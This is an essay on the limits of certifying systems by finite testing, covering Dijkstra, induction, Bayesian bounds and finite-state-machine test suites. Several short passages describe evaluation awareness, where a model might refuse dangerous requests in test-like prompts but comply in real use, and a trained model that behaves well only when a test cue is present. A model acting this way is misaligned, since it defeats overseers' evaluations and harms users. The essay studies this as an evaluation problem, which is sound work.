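# Whether finite testing can certify a system's behaviour over unbounded input spaces

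## What it would mean to certify a system by testing it

Testing a computer system means giving it chosen inputs and checking the outputs. This is usually how people find out whether a program works, and developers of large language models (programs such as Claude, which take in text and produce more text) also depend on it. For example, outside evaluators including the AI Security Institute and METR tested Claude Fable 5.2 before Anthropic released it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

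A tester can try only finitely many inputs, and a system in use will receive others that nobody tried. Software engineers have long asked what passing the tests justifies believing about those other inputs. The underlying problem is the much older philosophical problem of induction, which concerns how observed cases can support a claim about unobserved ones.

### Inputs, specifications and failures

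The *input space* of a system is the set of all inputs it could receive, including sequences of inputs of any length it accepts. A *specification* states which outputs are acceptable for which inputs, and a *failure* is an output that breaks the specification. A *bug* is a flaw in the program that can cause a failure. A program can contain a bug for years without failing, as long as nobody supplies an input that triggers it. For an adder, a circuit that adds two whole numbers, an input is a pair of numbers and the specification is just that the output equals their sum.

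*Testing System Intelligence* (Sifakis, 2023) describes the standard set-up, in which a generator supplies test cases, the system responds, and an *oracle*, which may be a program or a human expert, decides whether each response meets the specification. For a language model, the oracle's job is the hard part. Sifakis thinks such models are almost impossible to test rigorously, first of all because nobody has characterised precisely how a response should relate to a prompt. This is true of a chatbot's job as a whole, but less true of parts of it. For example, a developer can require that the model never output a certain password, and a very simple program can check that. The idea that requirements can be exact without being complete goes back at least to Edsger Dijkstra's *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970).

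*Behavioural evaluation* judges a system only by its outputs for chosen inputs. It needs only *black-box* access, in which the tester supplies inputs and reads outputs without seeing the system's internal workings. With *white-box* access, the tester can also examine the internals, such as a program's source code or a neural network's weights, but may not understand them. Sifakis uses the term "white-box testing" only when the tester has a model of the system that can guide the choice of tests. In 2023 he argued that only black-box testing was possible for neural networks, because their complexity and non-linear arithmetic prevented testers from extracting such a model.

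Certification is harder still when a system can tell a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation awareness* is behaviour that depends on cues that a test is under way. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous request when the prompt reads like a test question, but comply when the same request appears deep in a long working session. The cue is part of the input, so in principle a tester could include inputs that lack it. But the tester may not know what the cue is, and then every test may contain it.

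### Two claims, and what certifying them requires

Passed tests might support either of two conclusions. The *universal claim* is that the system fails on no input in a stated space. The *rate claim* is that the system fails less often than a stated frequency when inputs are drawn in a stated way. One failure refutes the universal claim but not necessarily the rate claim.

Rate claims can use different units. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, suggest failures per unit of time for a system that actively controls something dangerous, and the probability of failure on demand for an emergency shut-down system, which acts only when something else has gone wrong. Their most familiar example is the requirement that civil airliners have fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour, a figure that excluded software faults.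 Even at that rate, they estimate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

A claim about a system's failure rate depends on how the test inputs are drawn. The frequencies with which inputs occur in real use make up a system's *operational profile*, and users with different profiles can see very different failure rates from the same program. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of operating systems, whose reliability differs greatly from one site to another. A failure rate based on ordinary use gives little assurance against an attacker, who looks for inputs that make the system fail.

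Dijkstra (1970) argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that a system needs to be correct on every input, even though an input that never comes up does no harm, because nobody knows in advance which inputs will come up. His example was a circuit in a machine at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. The circuit would perform practically none of its possible multiplications in its working life, but a programmer who writes "the product" does not want to stop and ask which factors are safe. He also argued that correctness matters more as programs grow, because if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly p^N. A program with a thousand components, each 99.9% likely to be correct, therefore has only about a 37% chance of being correct throughout.

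To *certify* a system is to justify a universal claim or a claim about a rate, to a stated standard and under stated assumptions. This requires more than raising confidence. A thousand correct sums make it more likely that an adder is sound, but they don't establish that this likelihood meets a given threshold. A University of Washington course slide says that testing cannot show a program to be correct, but calls the point "largely immaterial" because the objective is to build confidence. That seems fair for much everyday software. It is less helpful to a regulator deciding whether an aircraft may carry passengers, because the regulator has a numerical requirement and needs something to compare with it. Littlewood and Strigini also describe validation as gaining confidence, but they mean confidence that a system has reached a definite goal, and they want a rigorous demonstration when that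 goal is a number.

### Trying every input

If the input space is small enough, testing every input can certify the universal claim with hardly any theory. Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision*, did this for functions such as sine and logarithm in 13 software libraries. Single precision, a format that stores a number in 32 bits, has 2^32 − 2^24 values, a little over four billion. They ran each one-argument function on all of them and compared the answers with a more precise calculation, so the largest error they report is the true maximum. Functions of two such numbers have up to 2^64 input pairs, which was too many to test with their resources, so they searched for inputs that produce large errors. The largest errors they found for these functions are therefore only lower bounds on the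 maximum.

Each extra bit of input doubles the number of tests needed to cover every case. An adder for two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible input pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years, hundreds of billions of times the age of the universe.

| Input space | Number of inputs | Time at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| One single-precision number | 4.3 × 10^9 | 4.3 seconds |
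| Two 27-bit integers (Dijkstra's multiplier) | 1.8 × 10^16 | about 7 months |
| Two single-precision numbers | up to 1.8 × 10^19 | about 585 years |
| Two 64-bit integers | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^22 years |
| A million tokens, vocabulary of 100,000 | 10^5,000,000 | about 3 × 10^4,999,983 years |

Dijkstra estimated that testing the multiplier exhaustively, at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, would take more than 10,000 years. Faster hardware has made that test feasible, but a tester a thousand times faster can cover only about ten more bits of input in the same time.

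The last row of the table is a language model, which reads text as *tokens*, chunks that are typically a word or part of a word. Its *context window* is the most text it can take in at once. The News International's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks* gives a window of a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. Suppose, for illustration, that its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Each of the million positions can hold any of them, so there are (10^5)^(10^6) = 10^5,000,000 full-length inputs. Inputs of only eight tokens, the length of a short sentence, already outnumber the adder's input pairs. Nearly all of the long sequences are gibberish, but excluding the gibberish hardly helps, because 10^1,000,000 sequences would remain even if only ten tokens were plausible at each position.

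So an input space can be finite and yet without practical limit, meaning that the list of inputs has an end but no tester will ever cover more than a negligible fraction of it. Some finite set of tests would still settle the matter, but that set is too large for anyone to run.

Even 10^5,000,000 is too low an estimate of the task. Sifakis points out that exhaustive black-box testing is possible only for memoryless functions on finite domains, where the output depends only on the present input. A system with memory must be tested on sequences of inputs. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and improves its outputs using its own notes, so text that has left the context window can still affect what the model does. AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5* lists 1.0 as the only permitted temperature, the setting that governs how much randomness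 goes into the choice of each token. At 1.0 the model draws tokens according to the probabilities it has computed, so it can pass a test once and still fail when given the same input again.

### Why a passed test reveals little about the next input

Engineers in other fields also manage well without testing everything. An engineer who has loaded a bridge with 20 tonnes and then with 40 does not need to test it at 30, because the deck's deflection varies smoothly with the load, following known equations. Failure usually comes from too much of something identifiable, such as weight.

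Software offers no such assurance by default. A program makes discrete choices, doing one thing if a condition holds and another if it doesn't. Two inputs that differ only in their last digit can therefore run through entirely different code. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that validators of software cannot assume continuity, and that failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from an excess of some stress. Rushby writes in *Automated Formal Methods Enter the Mainstream* (2007) that, because behaviour jumps at each discrete choice, there is "no basis for extrapolating from examined to unexamined cases".

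A bug in Microsoft's spreadsheet program Excel 2007 shows how narrow a jump can be. Given 850 × 77.1, which is 65,535, Excel displayed 100,000. BetaNews' *Microsoft Acknowledges Floating Point Bug in Excel 2007* (2007) reported an explanation from Microsoft's David Gainer. Excel had stored the right result, and doubling the cell correctly gave 131,070, but the program displayed the wrong value for 12 of the 9.214 × 10^18 numbers it could store. Six of them were less than 0.00000000005 below 65,535, and the other six were equally close below 65,536. When BetaNews multiplied whole-number factors of 65,535, Excel displayed the right answer.

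The universal claim about Excel's display was therefore false, but whether a rate claim is true depends on how the numbers are chosen. A tester who picked stored numbers at random, all equally likely, and checked a billion a second would wait 24 years on average for the first failure. Spreadsheet users instead multiply quantities by numbers with one or two decimal places, and somebody ran into the fault after the beta test had missed it.

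*Adversarial examples* are a reason not to count on continuity when testing neural networks, even though most of the networks' arithmetic is smooth. These are inputs, often images, altered so slightly that the oracle cannot tell them from the originals, but the network misclassifies them. A smooth function is of little use to a tester without a known limit on its steepness. Text also has nothing halfway between one token and the next, and adding the word "not" to a request ought to change the answer.

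But Rushby's "no basis" is too strong for ordinary programs, which tend to work well after fairly coarse testing. *Proving Programs Continuous*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, accepts that a program may behave entirely differently at any new value, and attributes the practical success of testing to programmers, who prefer abstractions that are easy to reason about and so tend towards continuity. Several programs, such as sorting and shortest path, are continuous, and the commentary introduces a method by Swarat Chaudhuri, Sumit Gulwani and Roberto Lublinerman for proving this. Some programs have a stronger property, Lipschitz continuity: for some constant K, changing the input by d changes the output by at most K × d. A tester who knows K can draw conclusions about untested inputs. If the tests on a single numerical input are d apart, every input between them is within d/2 of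 a tested one, so its output must be within K × d/2 of a checked output. But K has to come from an analysis of the program, because the program might jump between any two tests.

### Dijkstra's remark

Dijkstra closes his discussion of the 27-bit multiplier with the best-known sentence on the subject: "Program testing can be used to show the presence of bugs ..."

Dijkstra's remark concerns the universal claim that a program fails on no input. One failed test refutes that claim, and passed tests prove it only if they cover the whole input space. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the remark, lists the obvious exceptions: functions with a small finite set of inputs, and the tested inputs themselves. Neither affects the argument, which assumes a space too large to exhaust. Dijkstra had little interest in rate claims. In *Concern for Correctness* he says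 that a programmer has done a decent job only when the program is flawless, not when it works most of the time. He also dismisses random sampling there because, he argues, it will miss whole classes of critical cases. A statistician could agree and still defend a rate claim, provided those classes come up rarely enough in use.

Dijkstra's sentence also applied to a mechanism that the tester treats as a black box, a condition that is lost when the sentence is quoted alone. His remedy was to study the mechanism's structure until one can conclude that if certain cases work, "all others must work as well" (*Concern for Correctness*). Reasoning then covers the great majority of inputs, and testing covers the few that remain. Bishop, Bloomfield and Cyra (2013) developed an approach of this kind that combines an analysis of monotonicity with a defined set of tests. It applies to continuous monotonic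 functions, whose output never reverses direction as the input grows. Once the analysis has shown that a function is monotonic, its outputs at 10 and 11 bound its output at 10.5.

Without the analysis, the same two results would not constrain the output at 10.5. The extra knowledge may concern the program's structure, as it does here, or how the tester chose the inputs, or which faults the system could have had. Knowing the possible faults is the starting point of eliminative induction, in which a claim gains support as evidence rules out its rivals. What must someone know about a system, besides its test results, before those results support a claim about untested inputs?

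## Why eliminating alternatives needs a bounded set of them

A tester who sees a thousand correct outputs and concludes that the program is correct has used *enumerative induction*. This kind of argument infers "all A's are B" from "some A's are B", and more instances are supposed to give more support. *Eliminative induction* starts from a list of rival hypotheses, and a passed test is evidence only if the program would probably have failed it had one of those rivals been true.

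### From counting instances to removing rivals

*A Survey of Inductive Generalization* (Norton, 2002) quotes an objection to enumerative induction from the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus. He argued that anyone generalising from particular cases must survey either all of them, which is impossible because they are infinite, or only some, in which case an omitted one may contradict the conclusion. The nineteenth-century logician William Stanley Jevons gave the example of the formula x² + x + 41, which produces a prime for every whole number x from 1 to 39 but gives 1,681, or 41 × 41, at x = 40. A program that answered "prime" for every value of this formula, tested in order from x = 1, would pass its first 39 tests and fail the fortieth.

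Norton thinks the argument can survive such counterexamples, since any inference that goes beyond its evidence will sometimes fail. He objects instead that its form doesn't show how strong it is. If one uncharged fluorine atom has nine electrons, we can be confident that they all do. But nobody should infer from our solar system's nine planets (as astronomers then counted them) that every solar system has nine. The two arguments have the same form, but they differ in strength because of what we know about atoms and planets. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill had also asked why a single instance is sometimes enough, when countless black crows would not outweigh one reliable witness to a grey one.

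Francis Bacon, who called induction by simple enumeration "puerile", proposed in 1620 to replace it with tables. To find the nature of heat, he listed 28 instances of hot things, then similar things that lacked heat, then 41 instances in which heat was present to different degrees. He eliminated fourteen candidates that the tables contradicted and concluded that heat is motion. Norton finds the execution poor, because many of the hot things listed, such as sulphuric acid and "hairy substances", show no visible motion. A deeper difficulty was that even careful elimination could not have led Bacon to an answer that wasn't among his candidates. Heat is energy spread at random over the many small parts of a system, and nothing of that kind was visible in the instances he collected.

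Mill's methods for finding causes have a similar requirement. His method of difference compares two cases that agree in every circumstance except one. If the effect occurs only where that circumstance is present, the circumstance is the cause or an indispensable part of it. Mill called this elimination, borrowing the term from algebra, and Norton warns that it is not closely connected with eliminative induction. But an investigator using the method still has to know that the two cases agree in everything else that matters.

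The economist John Maynard Keynes (1920) argues in *Pure Induction* that repeated instances can push a generalisation towards certainty if two conditions hold, both of which must come from some other source. The generalisation must start with a finite probability, meaning one definitely above zero, and if it is false, there must be a finite chance that the next instance will show it. The instances must also be distinct enough that nobody could infer one from another.

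The second condition failed in a case from physics. By the 1950s, Norton recounts, every known fundamental law was symmetric between left and right, and physicists expected all fundamental laws to be. Then Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang noticed that nobody had checked the weak force, which governs some kinds of radioactive decay. Experiments soon showed that this symmetry does not hold for it. More experiments on the other forces would have added instances of the symmetry but could not have exposed the exception.

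Keynes proposed a principle of *limited independent variety* to secure the first condition. It holds that the facts in a system, however numerous, follow from a smaller number of basic constituents and laws. If so, the possible explanations are limited and each can have a finite starting probability. *The Structure of Physical Individuals*, a chapter of *Nature and Necessity*, offers a modified version meant to make induction reasonable without assuming that no two properties of a thing are ever independent.

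Whether the natural world has limited variety is debatable, but computer programs of a fixed size certainly do. A 1,000-byte file can hold at most 2^8,000 different programs, a huge but finite number. This limit doesn't help a tester much, because the possible programs include ones that are wrong on only a single input, and a typical test has almost no chance of exposing any particular one of them.

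### The two steps

The modern description of eliminative induction has two steps. McCoy (2021), in *Meta-Empirical Support for Eliminative Reasoning*, takes it from the philosophers John Norton and Patrick Forber. In Norton's version, some premises define a universe of theories, one of which is assumed to be true, and other premises let the reasoner eliminate theories from it. In Forber's version, the reasoner constructs a space of possibilities, then uses observations to eliminate alternatives in it.

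Norton (1994), in *Science and Certainty*, gives the example of someone who has seen many black ravens and wants to conclude that all ravens are black. Norton adds a *premise of greater generality*, that for biological reasons all ravens must be the same colour. This is equivalent to saying that all ravens are black, or all are white, or all are green, and so on through every colour. The observations eliminate every hypothesis except the first, so the conclusion follows by deduction.

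If we assume that all ravens are the same colour, one black raven is enough to show that they are all black. A second adds nothing, unless someone doubts the first observation. Without that premise, a white raven remains possible even after a million black ones. Nearly all the support for the conclusion therefore comes from the premise rather than the observations. The premise has to exclude some hypotheses, in this case all those on which ravens vary in colour, but it doesn't have to leave a finite list. Norton explicitly allows an infinite universe of alternatives. Similarly, a proof that a function is monotonic lets a tester exclude every non-monotonic behaviour before running any tests.

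Norton accepts that the premise itself needs support from evidence that falls short of proof. He claims that the eliminative method improves on enumerative induction by moving the risk of error from a rule to a statement about ravens, which a biologist can investigate. The rule is "infer from the instances to the generalisation", and it is hard to see how anyone could check its reliability.

His main example suggests that the premise can sometimes be very secure. In 1900 Max Planck derived a formula for the radiation from a hot black body by supposing that certain oscillators could have only energies that were whole-number multiples of hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a constant. The formula fitted the measurements, but that didn't exclude some other theory in which energy was continuous, as classical physics required. Paul Ehrenfest in 1911 and Henri Poincaré in 1912 did exclude it.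 Apart from some uncontroversial auxiliary assumptions, they assumed only that the radiation consists of a very large number of parts exchanging energy in equilibrium. From this and the observation that the total energy is finite, they proved that there must be a discontinuity in the allowed energies. A critic could still deny that the system was in equilibrium. James Jeans tried this, could not make it work, and became a leading supporter of quantum theory.

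### How large should the universe be?

Norton advises making the universe of possibilities very large, so that the premise defining it is weak and hard to doubt. A larger universe is more likely to contain the truth, but McCoy replies that if size were all that mattered, a reasoner could admit every logically possible hypothesis and would then learn nothing beyond the evidence itself.

Suppose a program reads ten bits and outputs one bit. It has 1,024 possible inputs and so 2^1,024 possible input-output functions, exactly one of which is correct everywhere. A tester tries 1,000 different inputs, and the program passes each time. The tests eliminate all but 2^24 functions, about 16.8 million. But the remaining functions include every possible combination of answers on the 24 untested inputs, so on any one of those inputs, half of them are right and half are wrong. If the tester began by treating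 all the functions as equally likely, the probability that the program gets any given untested input right is 1/2 both before and after the tests.

So the universe has to be large enough to contain the truth and small enough for the tests to bear on untested inputs. McCoy argues that advocates of eliminative induction have no principled way to choose its size. Norton says that a general and uncontroversial premise can put a conclusion beyond reasonable doubt, but people can agree on a premise without having good evidence for it. Jon Dorling, who pioneered the study of such arguments in physics, suggested that an earlier round of elimination can supply the premise, but that round needed a premise too, which leads to an infinite regress.

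McCoy charges that these writers give pragmatic or heuristic reasons for their universe and then treat the conclusion as if they had given reasons to believe it. A heuristic reason shows that a hypothesis is worth pursuing. That is enough for many purposes, such as when a tester decides what to try next and reasonably works from a list of the faults programmers usually make. But to certify a program, the tester has to show that the list leaves out nothing that matters, and the list's past usefulness isn't evidence of that.

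Part of this criticism seems unfair to Norton. The equilibrium premise was well tested as well as uncontroversial, because physicists had specific evidence of what went wrong when they gave it up. McCoy's point holds better where no theory is that general, as with large neural networks, where nobody has a comparably well-tested premise about which functions a network might have learned.

### Alternatives that nobody lists

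Nelson Goodman gave the best-known demonstration that we cannot choose between hypotheses from their instances alone. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) he defined the predicate *grue*, which applies to things examined before some time t if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, so the same observations are instances of "all emeralds are green" and of "all emeralds are grue". Yet the two hypotheses predict different colours for every emerald not examined before t. Goodman's own solution relied on our habits of description, since people have successfully projected "green" from old cases to new ones many times but have never done so with "grue".

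Tests cannot distinguish a correct adder from one that gives the right sum for every pair of numbers tested before its release and zero for every other pair. Most people would reasonably dismiss the second possibility, because programmers don't write adders like that and no ordinary mistake would produce one. But this is a premise about how the program came to exist, which the tests did not establish. The premise is weaker for a system that can recognise tests. "The model behaves well whenever a certain cue is present" has much the same structure as "all emeralds are grue", and training might unintentionally produce such a model.

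Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) concerns hypotheses that, unlike grue, nobody has formulated. Stanford argued from the history of science that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that their evidence supported just as well, and that they are probably still failing to. One of Norton's examples fits this pattern. A physicist in 1905 would have been well justified in accepting Hendrik Lorentz's electrodynamics, which explained why experiments failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, but Einstein's special theory of relativity, published that year, turned out to explain it better.

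Unconceived alternatives damage eliminative induction more than most other kinds of argument. When a detective clears every suspect but one, the case against that one depends on the list of suspects including the culprit. If the culprit isn't on the list, checking the alibis more carefully will only make the detective more confident in the wrong answer.

### Attempts to secure the boundary

In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), John Earman replied that scientists should look for the alternatives. His example was general relativity, which McCoy discusses at length. Einstein's theory had few rivals for decades, mainly because few physicists tried to develop them. When physicists did try, they found what Earman called a "zoo" of alternative theories of gravity. He concluded that the earlier physicists had not been justified in giving Einstein's theory a high probability. He also described how to narrow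 down the alternatives by classifying possible theories by general properties, such as whether they are geometrical, and designing experiments that eliminate whole classes.

This is good advice for testers too, because a test that rules out a class of faults is more useful than one that rules out a single faulty program. But it doesn't settle where the classification should stop. McCoy objects that a scheme of classes is itself a universe that needs a justification, so the same problem arises for the scheme. Earman expected exploration to keep revealing new possibilities, and he was content with a method whose results stay provisional.

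In *The Advancement of Science* (1993), Philip Kitcher argues that a hypothesis gains support when its alternatives are eliminated, without assigning probabilities to any of them. Vineberg finds this unsatisfactory in *Eliminative Induction and Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1996) and argues that an eliminativist needs probability theory. She notes that it may not be possible in practice to eliminate all but one of the alternatives. If several remain, Kitcher's account provides no probabilities for comparing them.

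A program that fails on one input in 100 could still pass 1,000 random tests by luck. Passing therefore never strictly eliminates the possibility that the program has this failure rate, and a tester who wants to call it eliminated has to say how unlikely that luck is. Some safety engineers count the specific doubts they have removed, called defeaters, without turning the count into an ordinary probability.

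In his later answer, which he calls the material theory of induction, Norton gives up the search for a universal rule. He argues in his survey that particular facts justify particular inductions. The generalisation about fluorine is strong because every uncharged atom of an element has the same number of electrons, and the one about planets is weak because no such fact holds for solar systems. I think this is the most useful of the three replies for a tester, who can look for a fact about the program, or about how people built it, that connects the tested inputs to the untested ones. But it doesn't help when nobody knows such a fact, and knowing one usually requires another induction.

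### Whether a failed search for rivals is evidence

If nobody can prove that the list of alternatives is complete, perhaps a long and unsuccessful search for more of them can at least make it likely. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that it can, under stated assumptions. Let T be the claim that a theory agrees with all past and future observations, Y the number of alternatives to the theory, and F the fact that scientists have looked for alternatives and found none. The main assumptions are these:

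- Once we know Y, learning F tells us nothing further about T.
- The difficulty of finding alternatives is independent of how many there are.
- More alternatives never make a failed search more likely.
- More alternatives never make it more likely that the theory scientists hold is the right one.

If the number of alternatives affects both the search and the theory's prospects in at least one case, then P(T | F) > P(T). This holds even if there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as one isn't certain that there are.

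McCoy compares this to an Easter egg hunt. If a thorough hunt in a garden finds no eggs, there are probably few or none left. He thinks evidence of this kind, which comes from observing the research process, can give eliminative induction the justification its advocates failed to supply.

The theorem shows that support increases, but not by how much. Dawid and colleagues point out that a failed search also supports another explanation, perhaps more strongly, which is that the problem is too hard for the people searching. The size of the increase therefore depends on how likely the searchers are to be competent. As a hypothetical example, suppose a theory is equally likely to have no rivals or several, and that when there are several, competent searchers miss them all 10% of the time and poor searchers 90% of the time. If we are 90% sure that the searchers are competent, a failed search raises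 the probability of "no rivals" from 50% to about 85%. If we are only 10% sure, it rises to about 55%.

Dawid and colleagues count two theories as the same if they differ only in a detail such as the value of a parameter, which keeps the number of alternatives manageable. A tester can't ignore small differences between programs in this way, because a program that is wrong on even one input is not correct. For any input x, anyone can propose the alternative that the program is correct except on x. The argument can therefore apply only to plausible ways in which a fault could have arisen, and someone has to judge which ones are plausible.

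### Bayesian elimination and its ceiling

James Hawthorne argued in 1993 that Bayesian reasoning is a form of eliminative induction, a thesis that McCoy and Vineberg both discuss. Each hypothesis starts with a probability. When evidence arrives, the reasoner multiplies that probability by how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Evidence can eliminate a false hypothesis without contradicting it, as long as the evidence was much less likely under that hypothesis than under a rival. Vineberg notes that although some alternative must lose probability when a hypothesis gains it, that alternative may simply be "the hypothesis is false" rather than an explicit rival.

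Suppose a tester has three hypotheses about a program, each with a starting probability of 1/3: it never fails, it fails on one input in 100, or it fails on one input in 10^9. The tester draws 1,000 inputs independently at random, and the program passes on all of them.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of 1,000 passes | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fails | 1/3 | 1 | 0.49999 |
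| Fails once in 100 | 1/3 | 0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004 | 0.00002 |
| Fails once in 10^9 | 1/3 | 0.999999 | 0.49999 |

The tests have nearly eliminated the second hypothesis, and its probability has gone almost equally to the other two. The probability of the universal claim has therefore risen only from 1/3 to about 1/2. Raising it to 99% would take about 4.6 billion passes, or 146 years at one test a second.

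A claim about the failure rate is much better supported. The probability that the program fails less than once in 10,000 inputs is now 99.998%. But this figure also depends on which hypotheses the tester listed. Suppose the tester had included a fourth hypothesis, that the program fails once in 2,000 inputs, and had given each of the four a starting probability of 1/4. A program with that failure rate would pass 1,000 random tests about 61% of the time, so after the same passes the probability of the rate claim would be only 77%.

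The limit on the universal claim has a simple general form. Let H be the claim that the program never fails. Divide the alternatives into R, those that the tests can reach, and U, those that pass every test the tester can run. The starting probabilities of H, R and U add up to 1. Let E be the evidence that the program passed every test. H and U both made E certain, so Bayes' theorem gives

P(H | E) = P(H) / (P(H) + P(U) + P(R) × P(E | R)).

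More tests reduce P(E | R), the chance that a program in R would have passed them all. At best this falls to zero, which leaves

P(H | E) ≤ P(H) / (P(H) + P(U)).

That is the ceiling, which equals (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2 in the example, where U is "fails once in 10^9". The formula is only approximate there, because a few billion passes would begin to count against U. It is exact for a fault whose trigger never appears in the tests, such as a failure that occurs only when a model finds no cue that it is being tested. Keynes's second condition then fails completely, and no number of passes can distinguish H from U.

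### Who may set P(U)

The ceiling now depends on P(U), which cannot be determined from passed tests. The equal thirds in the example were an arbitrary choice. Keynes criticised Jevons for similarly assuming that an unexamined hypothesis is as likely to be true as false when we have no special information. Equal shares depend on how one divides the possibilities. If the tester replaces "fails once in 10^9" with ten hypotheses, from once in 10^9 to once in 10^18, and gives all twelve hypotheses equal probability, the ceiling falls from 1/2 to 1/11.

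Strevens (2004) argues in *Bayesian confirmation theory* that Bayesian theory, as people usually apply it, constrains our inductive habits, whereas Colin Howson sees it as only a framework for organising whatever habits we prefer. Strevens attributes the constraint to the Principal Principle, David Lewis's rule that belief should match known objective chances. Under this rule, everyone must agree that a program that fails on one in 100 inputs has a 99% chance of passing one random test. But the rule doesn't constrain P(U) unless someone knows the chance that a program of this kind contains a fault the tests can't reach.

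Past experience might provide an estimate of that chance. Dawid and colleagues suggest basing the starting probabilities for a new theory on the record of similar theories, and a company could likewise check how often its earlier programs turned out to have faults that testing had missed. The record would have to come from similar programs, written and tested in similar ways. It would also tend to be too favourable, since it includes only faults that somebody eventually found.

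The developer usually wants to sell the program, so they shouldn't set P(U) alone. By declaring P(U) to be a millionth of P(H), they could raise the ceiling to 99.9999% without running a single test. A regulator or customer can instead choose the ceiling they require and use the formula to calculate how small the developer must show P(U) to be. For a ceiling of 99%, P(U) can be at most 1/99 of P(H), and for 99.9%, at most 1/999. If the developer can't justify a figure that low, more tests of the same kind won't help. They need different tests that can detect some of the faults in U, or knowledge of the program that rules those faults out. For some simple machines, engineers can justify a limit on the possible faulty versions, called a fault domain, that leaves U empty.

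## Systems for which a finite test set settles every input

A few tests can settle a program's behaviour on infinitely many inputs if the tester already knows enough about what the program could compute. Suppose a program computes a polynomial of degree at most d, and its specification is also such a polynomial. If the two agree at d + 1 different points, they agree everywhere, because their difference is a polynomial of degree at most d, which can't be zero at d + 1 points unless it is zero everywhere. When d is 2, for example, correct answers at three different points show that the program is correct for every real number.

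If the tester is wrong about the degree, the same answers establish very little. For tested points x₀ to x_d, adding (x − x₀)(x − x₁)…(x − x_d) to the correct polynomial gives a polynomial of degree d + 1 that passes every test and is wrong at every other point.

Parity functions are a second case. The parity of a set of bits (their XOR) is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and otherwise 0. Suppose a program reads n bits and outputs the parity of some subset of them, but possibly the wrong subset. If the subset is wrong, at least one bit is in either the program's subset or the correct one, but not both. Flipping that bit always changes whether the program's answer is right, so the program fails on exactly half of all inputs. If a tester draws k inputs independently, with all inputs equally likely, the tests miss the fault with probability 2^-k. For 20 tests that is less than one in a million,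 whether the program reads 30 bits or 3,000. To be certain, a tester can run n tests, each with a different bit set to 1 and the rest set to 0. The program outputs 1 only when that bit is in its subset, so the tests identify the subset exactly.

By contrast, the ten-bit program could have been any function at all, so 1,000 correct answers left even odds on each of the 24 untested inputs. If the tester had known that the program computed a parity, ten tests would have been enough, because far fewer functions would have been possible on the same input space.

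The number of tests needed depends on more than the size of that set. Three tests are enough to identify any quadratic, even though there are infinitely many. By contrast, if a program with a ten-bit input is either correct or wrong on exactly one input, there are only 1,025 possibilities, but the tester has to try all 1,024 inputs to be sure it is correct. A finite suite works when every faulty alternative fails at least one of its tests, and it is practical when it is small. Sets that allow such a suite are unusual, and for circuits in general there are proofs that a circuit can pass its tests and still fail on other inputs.

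### Machines with memory

Many devices produce outputs that depend on earlier inputs as well as the present one. A *Mealy machine*, one kind of finite state machine, is a simple model of such a device. It has a finite set of states, including an initial state, and a table that gives an output and a next state for each state and input. Even a machine with only two possible inputs has an infinite input space, because input sequences can be of any length.

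*New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2025) uses the example of a turnstile that starts locked and has two inputs, a coin (c) and a push on the bar (p).

| State | Coin | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | no response; becomes unlocked | "locked"; stays locked |
| Unlocked | no response; stays unlocked | "free"; becomes locked |

The tester has this specification and a real turnstile, called the implementation, whose workings are hidden. A test is a sequence of inputs, such as ccp for two coins and a push, and the turnstile passes if it gives the specified output at every step. The tester can reset the turnstile to its initial state before each test.

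No finite set of tests is enough if the implementation could be any Mealy machine. If the longest test has N inputs, a machine could follow the specification for N inputs and then do something else. In *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites*, Bonifacio and Moura (2015) calculate, for any given suite, a size at which some faulty machine passes every test. They add one to the length of the shortest test that can't be turned into another test in the suite by inserting inputs, then multiply by the number of states in the specification. Their faulty machine links copies of the specification in a chain and changes one output in the last copy. No test in the suite is long enough to reach that output.

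Testers therefore choose a *fault domain*, a set of machines that they assume contains the implementation. A suite is *complete* for a fault domain if every machine in the domain that passes the suite gives the same outputs as the specification for every input sequence, whatever its length. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) describes the ideal suite as one containing a failing test for every alternative model of the system, which is the strictest form of eliminative induction.

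### The W-method

The most widely studied fault domain is the set of machines with at most m states, and a suite that is complete for it is called *m-complete*. M. P. Vasilevskii (1973) and Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, independently found a way to build such suites, now known as the W-method. Vaandrager, in *A New Perspective on Conformance Testing Based on Apartness*, gives a short recipe for it. It has two ingredients:

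- A *state cover* is a set of input sequences that between them reach every state of the specification. It includes the empty sequence, which reaches the initial state, and the beginning of every sequence in it.
- A *distinguishing set*, usually called a characterisation set, contains for every two states of the specification a sequence to which they respond differently.

If the specification has n states and the implementation has at most m = n + k, the suite contains every test formed by joining, in order, a sequence from the state cover, any sequence of up to k + 1 inputs, and a sequence from the distinguishing set. The specification must have no two equivalent states.

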